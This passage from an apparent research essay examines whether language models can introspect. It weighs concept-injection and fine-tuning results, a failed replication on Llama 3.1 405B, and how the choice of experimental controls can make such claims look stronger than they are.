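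Training can produce the behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa that tested fine-tuned models on concepts they hadn't seen in training. A little fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with 71.2% of concepts identified correctly and no false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes similar success with a 7-billion-parameter model. Macar and colleagues take the fine-tuning result as a sign that models have more of this ability than they normally show. But fine-tuning may instead have created the ability, much as a trained direction can produce an effect the network doesn't normally have. Before such training, the models in Ferrara's study answered no better than chance.

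*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models keep a privileged set of representations available for report and flexible reasoning, on top of much more automatic processing. This set could be a basis for accurate reports, because an injected concept might enter it and so become reportable. The model could still report "bread" without representing that someone had put the concept there.

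The best evidence comes from models that outsiders can't examine. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed attempt to reproduce Lindsey's result in a very large open model. The paper infers that the ability isn't a general property of large, fully trained models, and suggests that something in Anthropic's training may make the difference. The failure refutes the general claim if the experiment was sensitive enough, but it doesn't show that Claude introspects.

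Shiller argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different. This is fair because the missing tests are simple. Researchers could repeat the same injections with other questions, and use altered prompts in place of injections.

### Choosing a control

In both cases, the easiest control made the claim look stronger than it was. Comparison with a random direction made the effect in Llama-3.2-3B look specific to the cue, and comparison with trials without an injection made detection look reliable. Neither control would have shown an effect even if the main rival explanation were true, so neither could rule it out. A better way to choose a control is to start from the rival explanation and ask what else would change the output if it were true.

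The two claims also need different things held constant. In the cue study, it is unclear what the direction represents, so the question stays the same and the direction changes. An injection experiment keeps the injection the same and changes the question, because the researcher chose the concept but doesn't know whether "yes" means the model detected it. Using only random vectors as a control for injections would show whether the concept mattered, but the researcher could still mistake a push towards "yes" for detection.

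A strict control can also remove part of the effect that the claim describes. Shuffled directions may contain real information about the cue, and a model that used the same mechanism to detect odd prompts and odd hidden states would fail Singh and colleagues' comparison even though it had detected the injection. Failing that comparison counts against the claim that a model can identify the source of a disturbance, but not against the weaker claim that it can detect one.
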